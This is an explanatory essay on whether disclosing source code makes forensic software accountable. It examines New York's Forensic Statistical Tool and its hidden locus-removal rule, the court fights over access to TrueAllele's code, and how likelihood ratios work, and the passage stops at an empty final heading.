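# Does Source Code Disclosure Make Algorithmic Systems Accountable? The Record from Forensic Software and What It Implies for Neural Models

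## What source code disclosure is and what counts as accountability

Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Java. A compiler turns it into an executable, which a machine can run but people can read only with great effort. Source code disclosure means letting someone other than the developer see the source code. Most companies that sell software keep it secret, and few people object for most software. Objections grew when programs began to produce evidence against people, such as a breath-alcohol reading or a figure for how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to one suspect. For about two decades, defendants and researchers who support them have argued that no court should convict on the output of a program that the defence cannot read. Vendors and prosecutors mostly answer that testing shows whether a program works, and that disclosure would expose a trade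 secret for little gain.

The prosecution of Hunter Ryan Anderson for illegally possessing a gun is a recent example. Police in Pennsylvania found the gun in a bag that also held his ID. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether his was there. Police then sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose program TrueAllele calculated that the DNA data were 11.5 trillion times more probable if Anderson had contributed to the sample than if some other person had. His lawyers asked for the source code, the trial court refused, and Anderson pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, declining to authorise "a fishing expedition through TrueAllele's source code" (Bove, 2026).

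### The likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of standard places on the genome. Each place is a locus (plural: loci), and at each one a person has two alleles, one from each parent, which differ in how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats. A clean sample from one person shows at most two alleles per locus, and an analyst can sometimes do the comparison by hand. A swab from a gun may show five or six, some of them faint, while others are missing because there was too little DNA. Many combinations of people could have left such a pattern. Probabilistic genotyping is software for these samples. It runs through the possible combinations, uses a statistical model to compute how probable each would make the measured data, and reports a likelihood ratio (LR):

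LR = probability of the data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the defendant contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose that at one locus the data fit two genotypes (pairs of alleles), A and B. The model gives the data a probability of 0.8 if the contributor has A and 0.2 if the contributor has B, and 4% of people carry each. The defendant has A, so the top of the fraction is 0.8. For an unknown person the program weights each genotype by how common it is: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.04. The ratio is 20. At a second locus the defendant's genotype fits badly, because one of his alleles does not appear in the data. The invented figures for all three loci are these:

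| Locus | If the defendant contributed | If an unknown person did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 40 |

People inherit these loci more or less independently, so the program multiplies the ratios to get 20 × 0.5 × 40 = 400. Real tests use about twenty loci, which is how the totals reach the trillions. Every locus therefore affects the total. A program that left out the second one would report 800, and the printed result might not show that anything was missing.

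An LR of 400 multiplies the odds that the defendant contributed to the sample by 400. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 1,000, the DNA would raise them to 400 to 1,000, or a probability of about 29%. The LR therefore does not mean that he is 400 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. A sample also has no single correct LR, because the result depends on the model. Cybergenetics has published a comparison of nine methods on the data from one California murder case. The results run from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion, with TrueAllele's the highest. A spread of fourteen orders of magnitude can arise without a coding fault (a place where the code does something its makers did not intend or describe), because the methods differ in their assumptions and in how much of the data they use. Analysts' choices also affect the result. In *United States v. Ellis*, another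 gun case, the company ran the sample under several assumptions about the number of contributors, and prosecutors relied on a run that assumed four, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported the defendant.

Upturn, a nonprofit that filed a brief for the defence in a New Jersey case in 2020, distinguishes three layers at which such a program can fail: the scientific method, the company's statistical model, and the code that implements the model. Source code is the most direct evidence about the last layer.

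Breathalyzers raise the same problem, though the science is simpler. The device measures how much infrared light a breath sample absorbs, or how much current its alcohol produces in an electrochemical cell, or both. Software then checks the signals, averages them and uses stored calibration values to convert them into an alcohol concentration.

### What an admissibility hearing decides

Before a jury hears a figure of either sort, the defence can ask for an admissibility hearing, where a judge decides whether the method behind it is sound enough for use at trial. Under the Frye test, which some American states apply, the judge mainly considers whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Under the Daubert test, which binds the federal courts, the judge also considers whether the method can be tested, its error rates, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether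 standards govern its use. The side offering the evidence has to show that the method is more likely than not reliable, but does not have to show that the result is right.

A program can therefore pass even if no one outside the company has looked for coding faults. Anderson's experts objected that computer scientists and software engineers do not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove replied that the relevant community is forensic DNA identification, and that Daubert "is not a criminal discovery device". Such a ruling is a finding about a method, and is much weaker evidence that a particular version of a program carried out the method correctly.

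### Kinds of disclosure

Anderson's lawyers did receive the algorithm (the procedure that the code implements), the use of a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others to test it with, a log of changes to the code, and material on the company's own testing. All of these are forms of disclosure, and each is useful for a different purpose.

An executable lets an expert test the program on any samples, including ones the developer never thought to try. A change log lists what the developer has changed, so it reveals only faults the developer already knows about. Validation studies test the program on samples whose true answers the testers know, and their results hold for the version tested. In the New Jersey case, Upturn pointed out that the company had used a version of TrueAllele newer than every validation study the state cited. A calibration record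 shows whether an individual instrument passed a check against a known standard. Source code can't show this, since every device of the same model may run identical code while one of them has drifted. If a system learns its rule from data, its training data and the numbers it has learned matter too.

The same material can be disclosed to different readers. Publication lets anyone look, including people with no case pending. A regulator or a state laboratory can examine a program on everyone's behalf, if it has the staff and asks for the code. In criminal cases, if anyone sees the material, it is usually a defence expert under a protective order, a court order that lets named people see confidential material and forbids them to reveal it. EFF wants disclosure as the default, with protective orders only in exceptional cases. When an expert is bound by such an order, lawyers for later defendants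 may never hear what the expert found.

Whether anyone reads the code can depend on the terms of access. In a Montana drunk-driving case that reached the state's supreme court in 2011, the breathalyzer manufacturer CMI offered to show its source code to the defence expert at its headquarters in Kentucky, on condition that he destroy his computer's hard drive afterwards. He was willing to accept a protective order but thought CMI's agreements put his law licence at risk, so he did not sign them. The court held that the company had offered reasonable access. Elsewhere, prosecutors have defeated requests by showing that they never had the code. CMI swore in a Florida case that it could not reliably reconstruct one version of its software.

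### Accountability in four steps

People use "accountability" for anything from publishing a policy to resigning over a failure. For software that produces evidence, a narrower sense has the advantage that one can check it against the record. It has four steps:

1. Somebody discovers an error.
2. Somebody identifies its cause.
3. The developer or the operator corrects it.
4. Someone answers for it, or the people it affected get a remedy, such as a new test, a reopened case or a withdrawn charge.

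A case can stall at any of them. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, injured patients in six accidents, three of them fatal, and its makers and operators were slow to see that there was a problem, let alone that software was causing it. The court-martial of an American brigadier general went further. Jonathan Zdziarski, an expert on Apple devices hired by the Army to examine phone evidence, found that commercial forensic tools had reported the wrong times for events on the phone. He also identified a cause. For a deleted app, a tool gave the time when the phone next started up instead of the time of deletion. The Army then dropped the most serious charges. That is a remedy, whether or not the vendors corrected their products.

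### The case for disclosure

Developers who refuse to disclose source code most often claim a trade secret privilege, a rule that lets them withhold information from a court. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that this privilege should not apply in criminal cases, where many judges had assumed it does. Her reasons are that history does not support it, that it harms defendants, and that developers can protect their interests without it. It also gives developers more protection than trade secret law itself, which guards a company against people who steal or misuse its secrets, not against a defence expert checking evidence. Wexler's conclusion, reprinted in part by Boing Boing (2018), explains that a uniform evidence rule yields unequal results because civil litigants have much broader rights to demand documents than criminal defendants have.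 Reform may not need legislation. As Samuelson (2017) observed in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, judges created the privilege in most states, so they can also abolish it.

A separate question is whether an expert who reads the code will find anything. *Seeking the Source*, by Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (three computer security specialists and a former federal magistrate judge), addresses it most fully. The paper starts from the premise that every substantial program contains coding faults. Testing can reveal faults, but there are too many possible inputs for it to prove that none remain. Some faults are almost invisible from outside. An encrypted version of Telnet, an old program for logging in to distant computers, used the same key most of the time, yet its output still looked random. A fault that brought down much of AT&T's long-distance network appeared only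 when certain events occurred within a hundredth of a second of each other.

A hostile outsider can find errors that the vendor's own staff miss. Programmers overlook their own mistakes, much as writers do. Testers check a program against its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. One study of 50 security flaws traced 22 of them to the requirements or specifications. When California hired independent teams to read the code of electronic voting systems that had already passed certification, their findings cast serious doubt on every system they examined.

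Much of this evidence is about security, where the danger is an attacker looking for a way in. Forensic software allows a more direct check. Testers can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies them, which should reveal any gross fault. A fault that only changes the size of the ratio is harder to catch, because nobody knows what the ratio should be even when the contributors are known. In the example above, 400 and 800 both point to the defendant, so both would count as correct if he did contribute.

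Bellovin and colleagues also describe a circular requirement in the case law. In 2013 a North Carolina appeals court denied a defendant's request for breathalyzer code because he had not shown that it would help him, which he could hardly do without reading it. They propose a different threshold, adapted from a criterion that the computer scientist Ronald Rivest devised for elections. If the inputs survive and the defence has everything it needs to recalculate the result independently, there is probably no compelling reason to examine the code. Otherwise, the defence should get the code. By that standard, the case for disclosure is stronger for breathalyzers than for DNA tests, because police do not normally keep the breath sample. The data files from a DNA test do survive, so the case for disclosure there depends on whether the published algorithm is complete enough to recalculate the result.

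### The case that source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms*, by a group of computer scientists and lawyers (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), looks at government decisions more broadly, including tax audits, airport screening and visas. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair.

They doubt that disclosure is sufficient, first because people who read code can miss its flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw that exposed much of the internet, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could inspect. The flaw remained for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of mistake missed it. A program's behaviour also depends on more than its source code. The same line can do different things depending on which version of other software the program calls,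 and a program that draws random numbers may give a different answer each time it runs. Nor can a reader tell from the code whether the agency used it in a particular case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, also rules out any general procedure that could decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. And where a system has learned its rule from data, the source code shows the learning method but not the rule.

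They argue that disclosing source code is often unnecessary because computer science offers other kinds of proof. Before it decides any cases, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, in effect a sealed digital copy of its rule, so that nobody can change the rule later without detection. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a decision followed from the sealed rule without revealing the rule. For some programs, a machine-checked proof can establish that the code meets its specification.

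One of Kroll and colleagues' main reasons for secrecy is that a tax cheat who learns the audit rule can change his return. That reason does not carry over to forensic software, because a suspect who reads a genotyping program cannot change his alleles. Their substitutes for disclosure also help less here. These work best when designers build them in from the start, which does little for a defendant facing a program already in use, and proof that the program applied the same rule to everyone would not help him much if the rule was wrong. Kroll and colleagues still see some use in reading code, which can show that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, so that a single test covers the class, and can suggest which inputs are worth trying. Their position is compatible with a court ordering disclosure, but harder to reconcile with the hope that disclosure will be enough.

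What remains in dispute is how much a reader of the code finds that testing, recalculation or a look at the calibration records would have missed. That is an empirical matter, and for any given case it comes down to five questions:

- What did the developer or the state disclose, to whom and on what terms?
- What did the people who saw it find? A coding fault that alters results differs from untidy code, and from a design choice that an expert dislikes.
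- By what method did they find it: reading, running the program, comparing it with another program, or going through records?
- Could somebody have found it otherwise? A fault that shows up in an ordinary test did not need source code, even if a reader of the code happened to notice it first.
- What changed afterwards, in the program and for the people whose cases had relied on it?

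## New York's Forensic Statistical Tool: an undisclosed rule found after a court order

In 2009, staff at New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, began designing their own probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Software consultants wrote the code. In October 2010, the DNA Subcommittee of the New York State Commission on Forensic Science recommended approval based on a validation study that the laboratory had run itself. The laboratory began using FST in April 2011. It estimated that it used the program in about 1,350 cases over the next five and a half years, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. About 50 jurisdictions, some as far away as Montana and Texas, sent samples to New York for testing.

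When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary. *The Right To Confert Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory also withheld the executable, even from experts who would have worked under a protective order. The paper was written by computer scientists, public defenders and DNA experts who testify for the defence. In 2012, after litigation in the Brooklyn case *People v. Collins*, the laboratory released its validation data on paper, and the defence team scanned the pages and retyped part of them.

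A gun case, *United States v. Johnson*, led to the code's disclosure. Police had found two guns in the Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying with his former girlfriend. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reported that in July 2016 the federal judge, Valerie Caproni, held that the code was relevant to a Daubert hearing. She was the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over, though only under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm in Ohio, reviewed the code and filed an affidavit, which the public could read only in part.

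In September 2017 ProPublica, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, asked Caproni to lift the protective order. The laboratory did not oppose this. Its general counsel wrote that the laboratory stood behind the science, and that the redactions in the experts' affidavits had worsened misunderstandings of the code. Caproni lifted the order in October, and ProPublica posted the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

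### What the function does

The defence experts' main finding was a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. Before FST multiplied the ratios from its 15 loci, the function went through them like this:

1. List every allele that appeared at the locus in any of the laboratory's repeat runs of the sample.
2. Take one of four population groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian, Hispanic), look up how common each listed allele is in that group, and add up the frequencies.
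3. If the sum is 0.97 or more, mark the locus for removal. If not, try the next group.
4. Once all the loci are done, delete the marked ones from the evidence, from the profile of the person under comparison and from the profiles of any known contributors.

Suppose that five alleles appear at a locus, with frequencies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.09 in one group. They add up to 0.98, which is over the limit, so FST would remove the locus for all four groups, even if the sum in the other three was well below the limit. FST calculated a separate likelihood ratio for each group and reported the lowest, as a precaution in the defendant's favour, but it calculated all four from the loci that remained. Removing a locus has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. The program did not notify the analyst, and the laboratory did not mention the rule in its publications on FST.

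The rule seems to have begun as a repair. The frequencies of all the alleles at a locus should add up to 1, so those of the alleles in a sample should never total more than 1, but in FST they could. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) lists several causes, including the minimum frequency that FST assigned to very rare alleles and stray DNA that added alleles to a sample. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, later testified that soon after its launch FST produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. This plausibly happened because models of this type give unobserved alleles whatever frequency remains, and that remainder is negative when the observed frequencies total more than 1. The laboratory took FST offline, recoded parts of it and had it running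 again by the summer of 2011. Matthews and colleagues call this a sloppy fix and found no evidence that anyone meant to disadvantage the defence.

The function only partly meets the definition of a coding fault given earlier. Its makers intended it, but it departed from the method they had described in publications and sworn testimony.

A locus that meets the condition usually provides little evidence about who left the DNA, because most people would fit if the alleles in the sample account for 97% of those in the population. But if a person carries one of the few alleles missing from the sample, that mismatch is evidence in his favour, and the function discards it.

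One of the laboratory's validation samples, labelled "pen B", shows that the effect can go either way. FST dropped three loci from it. Adams worked out what their ratios should have been, and Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, reprinted his figures:

| Locus | Ratio if kept | Ratio after removal |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.53 | 1 |
| D13 | 3.13 | 1 |
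| D16 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Product | 2.2 | 1 |

With all three loci included, the total would have been about 2.2 times higher, so the function understated the evidence against the person being compared. Dropping only D3 would have overstated the total by a factor of about 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.53).

### How much it changed the results

Once the code was public, Matthews and colleagues could measure the function's effect by running two copies of FST downloaded from ProPublica's GitHub page, one as the laboratory had used it and one with the function switched off. The second copy stood in for the original program, whose code nobody has released. They tested both on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, each with DNA from two or three known contributors. The function removed at least one locus from 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%.

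They then looked at what this did to the reported strength of the evidence. The laboratory described a ratio of 1 to 10 as limited support for the claim that a person had contributed, 10 to 100 as moderate, 100 to 1,000 as strong and anything higher as very strong, with matching labels for ratios below 1. The researchers compared the mixtures with their true contributors. They also took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed. The tables published by Matthews and colleagues give these totals:

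| | True contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Label changed | 36 | 116 |
| Moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Moved away from inclusion | 24 | 73 |
| Ratio above 1, function off | 990 | 23 |
| Ratio above 1, function on | 988 | 23 |

The paper concludes that the function skewed results towards error in both directions, lowering the ratios of people who had contributed and raising those of people who had not. The labels support this for contributors but not for non-contributors, whose labels moved away from inclusion more often than towards it. The number of false inclusions was the same with and without the function. The conclusion about non-contributors rests instead on a plot of their ratios, nearly all of which are so far below 1 that the upward shift does not change the label or, presumably, the jury's view.

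Although the totals were equal, turning the function on moved five non-contributors' results into false inclusion and five others out of it. The false inclusions also looked somewhat worse with the function on, since nine counted as moderate support or stronger, compared with five when it was off. These numbers are small, but they matter a good deal to the people affected, who would have had no means of finding out.

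Buckleton and colleagues, who develop the rival program STRmix, read the same data as showing an undesirable but small effect. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2019), which some of them had co-written, applied a near copy of FST's model to simulated three-person mixtures to test whether dropping a locus was conservative, meaning that it lowered the ratio and so favoured the defendant. On average, dropping a locus was conservative if the locus had six alleles but not if it had five. It usually helped people with rare alleles and often hurt people with common ones. Buckleton and colleagues infer from this that the function did not systematically help the prosecution.

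That inference is sound but limited, and pen B supports it. It also contradicts a New Jersey appeals court, which wrote in a 2021 case about TrueAllele that because of the dropped loci FST "was overestimating the likelihood of guilt". But a defendant cannot tell from an average over many defendants whether his own ratio was too high. He would need to know which loci the program had dropped in his case.

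### How the experts found it

Both sides in the argument over source code cite FST as an example, but they disagree about what led the experts to the function. EFF and the New Jersey court credit reading the code. The court wrote that the problem "was only learned through the adversarial examination of the source code". Buckleton and colleagues credit testing, which fits their broader claim that reading code alone rarely finds faults.

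Their evidence is an email from Adams. His team had run the pen B comparison on its copy of FST and "were concerned that it didn't match" the figure from either the validation study or an independent reproduction. They later traced the difference to the function. This account comes from the defence's own expert, so there is little reason to doubt it, and the court appears to have been wrong to say "only".

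Yet running pen B also depended on Caproni's court order, because the laboratory had refused for years to release either the executable or the code. The experts needed the order whether the laboratory supplied a working program in 2016 or they built one from the code they received. They also needed an earlier figure for comparison, which they got from the paper records released in *Collins*. The laboratory had done its validation study before it added the function, so the figure in those records presumably included all the loci.

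Reading the code revealed why the two numbers did not match. A mismatch can have many causes, including a typing mistake, which was possible here because the defence had copied the data from scanned pages. With only an executable, a patient tester might have worked out that some loci were missing, perhaps by changing the alleles at one locus at a time. It would have taken much longer to find the threshold of 0.97 and to learn that exceeding it in one population group was enough to trigger removal. In the code, a plain-English comment above the function states that it removes alleles if their frequencies sum to more than 0.97. Buckleton and colleagues accept that nobody tried to hide the function in the code, and that a reviewer could equally have found it by reading.

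An accurate note to the state commission, or a change log given to defendants, would also have revealed the rule, five years earlier and without anyone reading the code. Adams and colleagues report that after changing the program in 2011, the laboratory compared old and new results for twelve samples and two of them lost a locus, so its staff had examples of the effect. But these simpler disclosures depend on the developer recognising a change as important and reporting it, and the laboratory did neither.

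The protective order had kept Adams and his colleagues from sharing the code. The 104 affected mixtures were counted only after anyone could download the program.

### What the laboratory, its overseers and the courts did

The laboratory did not accept that it had made an error. Eugene Lien, another of its managers, swore in 2017 that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not need to go to the commission. That December, after reviewing the laboratory's response to the complaints and more than 1,700 pages of supporting documents, the DNA Subcommittee wrote that the laboratory had carried out adequate performance checks and that FST had not needed a new validation study. Matthews and colleagues dispute this, and their figure of nearly a quarter of mixtures is hard to reconcile with a change too minor to mention. The panel may still have been right that most results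 barely changed, but laboratories should have to report changes much smaller than those that would make results unreliable.

The discovery did not lead to a repair. Version 2.5, which ProPublica published, still contained the function. The New Jersey court wrote in 2021 that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated", but the laboratory explained the timing differently. It told its customers in September 2016 that it would introduce new technology the next year, including a DNA kit that covered more loci, because the FBI had raised the number it required. It adopted STRmix along with the new kit. O'Connor testified in 2018 that the laboratory was still using FST for samples processed with the old kit.

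Courts had begun to reject FST evidence before anyone outside had read the program's code. Mark Dwyer, a state judge in Brooklyn, excluded FST results from two cases in 2014. He excluded them from two more in October 2017 because he doubted that scientists accepted a program no other laboratory had adopted. Federal judges took a different view under the Daubert test. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), a robbery case, the Second Circuit upheld a decision to admit FST evidence about DNA on a glove. The trial judge had admitted the evidence after a five-day hearing at which Adams, who had reviewed the code, testified for the defence.

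The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled on FST the same year in *People v Williams* (2020). Cadman Williams had been convicted of a fatal shooting in the Bronx, and the laboratory had calculated that the DNA mixture on the gun was millions of times more probable if he had contributed to it. The majority held that the trial judge should not have admitted this result without a Frye hearing. It called the laboratory's position as FST's only developer and only user "an invitation to bias", and said that approval by the DNA Subcommittee could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community. Chief Judge DiFiore agreed that the case needed a hearing but disagreed with the majority's view of the laboratory, which she thought had worked under serious outside oversight.

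The court found the error harmless and let Williams's conviction stand, because there was video of the shooting, an eyewitness had identified him, and his former girlfriend testified that he had made her hide the gun. It reached the same result in a later case, in a memorandum reprinted by Leagle. The locus rule could hardly have influenced the decision in *Williams*, because the court reviewed the trial judge's rulings on the information available in 2014 and 2015. Secrecy did influence the decision, since the judges noted that the "black box" nature of FST had made it harder for Williams to show that scientists disagreed about the program.

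One defendant did win a new trial. A jury had convicted Daniel Rochat of murdering Barbara Vernieri, a family friend who worked at his father's estate agency in New Jersey, and he was serving a life sentence. Investigators had taken swabs from a kitchen sink in a flat he used. FST gave a ratio of 71.2 million for Vernieri's DNA in one of the samples, which connected her to the sink, but the same analysis favoured an unknown person over Rochat as the other contributor by 575 to 1. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the conviction because the state had not clearly shown that scientists generally accepted either FST or the laboratory's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA, which had produced the evidence from both sink samples.

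The judges in *Rochat* reversed because the laboratory's own validation and the approval of one state panel did not amount to general acceptance. They quoted at length from the 2021 ruling on what the review of FST had found, and called that analysis persuasive, but they did not find that the function had altered any figure in Rochat's case. The disclosed code helped make them sceptical, but the legal ground for reversal would have existed without it, so it would be a misreading to treat the case as a victory for code review.

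For most of the other defendants, nothing comparable happened. In 2017 a coalition of defence lawyers asked New York's inspector general to review every case that FST or the technique for small samples might have affected. When Caproni unsealed the code, the inspector general had not yet said whether she would investigate. The Subcommittee's letter in December answered the lawyers' criticisms of the methods, and later rulings and studies mention no systematic review of past cases. The laboratory could have done such a review by running its stored data through FST again with the function off. If casework resembled the validation mixtures, with one comparison per case, the function would have removed a locus in roughly 320 of the 1,350 cases and changed the label on the evidence in about 40. These are crude estimates, and only the laboratory had the files needed for an actual count.

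## TrueAllele: code access long refused, then granted, with little reported from it

The public laboratory that owned FST did not, in the end, oppose the release of its code, but the company that owns TrueAllele has resisted disclosure for more than a decade. Until 2021, judges nearly always ruled in the company's favour. Since then, a few defence experts have read at least part of the code under a court order that restricts what they may do with it.

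### The company's case for secrecy

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of source code, written in MATLAB, a language for mathematical work. Cybergenetics patented the program but kept the code out of the patents. At least ten other groups have developed similar software, and Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company and wrote the code, said in a declaration for a New Jersey murder case that a competitor could profit from seeing his. The Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court summarised his declaration in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) and accepted that the code is a trade secret.

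Perlin also argued that the defence did not need the source code. The company has published its method and lets people test the program online, and more than thirty validation studies had tested it by then. He said the code would also take too long to read, since a few dozen lines of its dense mathematics can take hours to decipher and a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish.

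The estimate of eight and a half years assumes that one person reads all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year. A reviewer checking whether the likelihood ratio is right would instead find the parts of the code that calculate it, run them on test data and trace the results, and could now give much of the reading to an AI system. The judges also used the estimate against the state, which had offered the defence a supervised visit with pen and paper. They replied that if reading the code by eye takes eight years, such a visit could not be a meaningful review.

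### Why most courts refused

A Pennsylvania appeals court was the first court to rule on whether TrueAllele was admissible, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). It reasoned that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code and that disclosure would hurt the company in the market. It relied on two peer-reviewed validation studies and did not mention that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts often cited *Foley*, including a California appeals court that in January 2015 overturned an order to give Martell Chubbs's lawyers the code.

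John Wakefield's case in New York partly concerned the constitutional right of defendants to confront the witnesses against them. In 2019 an appeals court agreed that TrueAllele's results were testimony covered by this right, but held that the witness was Perlin, whom the defence had been able to cross-examine. New York's highest court also refused access to the code in 2022.

The Nebraska Supreme Court gave a fuller answer to the software engineers' objection in *State v. Simmer* (2019). Nathaniel Adams, who had reviewed FST's code, testified that TrueAllele had achieved only the "illusion of validation" because nobody independent had confirmed that it does what Perlin says. Schwartz's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, written for New Jersey's attorney general, recounts the court's reply that Perlin had taken no part in ten of the validation studies, and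 that in the others his co-authors had staked their own reputations on the results. The court said that a code review might also have confirmed TrueAllele's reliability, but that the trial judge was entitled to rely on the studies.

Appeals courts usually ask whether a trial judge's decision was within the range the law allows, so a ruling like *Simmer* does not settle whether the code contains faults. Cybergenetics' own tallies are easy to misread for the same reason. According to its *Appellate Decisions* (2026), judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times after a challenge, and higher courts have affirmed its reliability in all nine appeals. *Pickett* is not one of the nine, because that appeal was about access to the code.

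A separate list, Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code*, covers 24 state prosecutions in which the code was an issue. It shows only two, *Pickett* and Virginia's *Commonwealth v. Watson*, with an order for access that no higher court had reversed. The list omits federal cases, including *United States v. Ellis*, where the defence got to see the code.

### The two rulings of 2021

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Analysts using conventional DNA methods identified Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. TrueAllele linked him to the revolver as well, and did not identify Ferrara in any sample.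 Perlin testified for two days at the Frye hearing. The defence asked for the code before cross-examining him, but the trial judge refused.

In February 2021 the Appellate Division reversed that decision. Its strongest argument was that a breathalyzer can be checked against a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. The judges reasoned that the closest substitute for such a check is to examine whether the code carries out the method correctly. They added that computer science was one of the fields whose acceptance mattered under Frye, and that no earlier court had looked at whether the code implemented the method.

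The judges also discounted the 36 validation studies, all conducted by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of these and had advised on the seventh. The judges called the line of rulings that followed *Foley* a "house of cards" because each court had relied on the one before and on Perlin's own evidence.

Under the ruling, a defendant must show a particular need for the code. The trial judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett had met this test, so the court ordered the state to produce the code and records of its design, testing, known bugs and changes.

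Part of the ruling rests on a doubtful reading of other cases. The judges treated FST and the rival program STRmix as programs whose faults code review had exposed, but the first sign of trouble with FST was a test result. STRmix's developers published a correction of what the briefs had said about their software (STRmix, 2021). Schwartz went further and argued that blind reading of code had never found an error in any probabilistic genotyping program. The brief also objected that earlier courts had not simply copied *Foley*, since several had rejected the same argument after hearing it from Adams or other experts. Both objections have force, but they do not answer the point that a likelihood ratio has no known true value.

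Three weeks after *Pickett*, the federal court in Pittsburgh, where Cybergenetics is based, ruled in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). Although the government said the company was unwilling to disclose the code, Judge Donetta Ambrose ordered disclosure under a protective order that the two sides were to negotiate. She wrote that the DNA evidence was central to the case and that *Pickett* had persuaded her. She also applied the Supreme Court's test for subpoenas in criminal cases, which asks whether the material is relevant, admissible and specifically identified. Her order is barely two pages long and takes most of its reasoning from *Pickett*, so it largely accepts that court's argument rather than reaching the same view independently.

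One detail in it suggests that someone may already have seen the code. The government had sent the court a draft protective order whose terms, by Ambrose's account, the company had complied with before. The only earlier protective order on the company's list is the December 2020 order in *Watson*.

### The terms of review

In *Pickett* the two sides had argued for months about the conditions of access. The company's first offer and the *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* that the trial judge issued on 1 March 2021 compare as follows:

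| | First offer | Court's order |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | A defence expert with no interest in competing products | Defence lawyers, and experts whom the company's side has had 14 days to challenge |
| Place | Wherever and whenever the company decides | The office of the producing side's lawyers, or another agreed place |
| Computer | Stand-alone, with no storage devices | Offline, in a secured room, with the code searchable |
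| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | Watching allowed, but only to prevent copying |
| Notes and copies | Handwritten notes, which the expert must hand over | Paper copies of limited portions for reports and court filings |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million | No fixed sum |

The company later let the expert keep his notes, and the state offered to host the review at the prosecutor's office. But the company still wanted the automatic liability and $3 million in insurance. Adams said he knew of no expert who would accept such a risk. The Appellate Division could find no case in which a court had imposed comparable terms. It noted that a model order for northern California patent lawsuits, which involve far more money, has no such penalty.

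The final order seems to be a lightly edited copy of a template for patent cases. It refers to "the patents asserted in this action", though this was a murder trial, and bars anyone who sees the code from working on patents related to TrueAllele for two years after the case. It is much fairer to the defence than the first offer, but it provides only for inspecting and searching the code, not for compiling or running it. Adams had told the court that he needed to run the code. His team had first noticed something wrong with FST by running it.

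Other clauses limit what anyone outside the case can learn. People who read the code may use it only for that prosecution. They may not put protected material in the public record, and they need a court's permission to file it under seal. Within sixty days of the end of the case they must return or destroy what they have, although lawyers may keep archive copies of experts' reports. The duty of secrecy continues until the company or a court releases them. The order covers copies, summaries, and any testimony or conversation that might reveal the material. An expert who found a fault in TrueAllele could tell the judge in *Pickett* but could not safely describe it to another defendant's lawyer, though anyone may ask the court to change the order.

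### What came of the reviews

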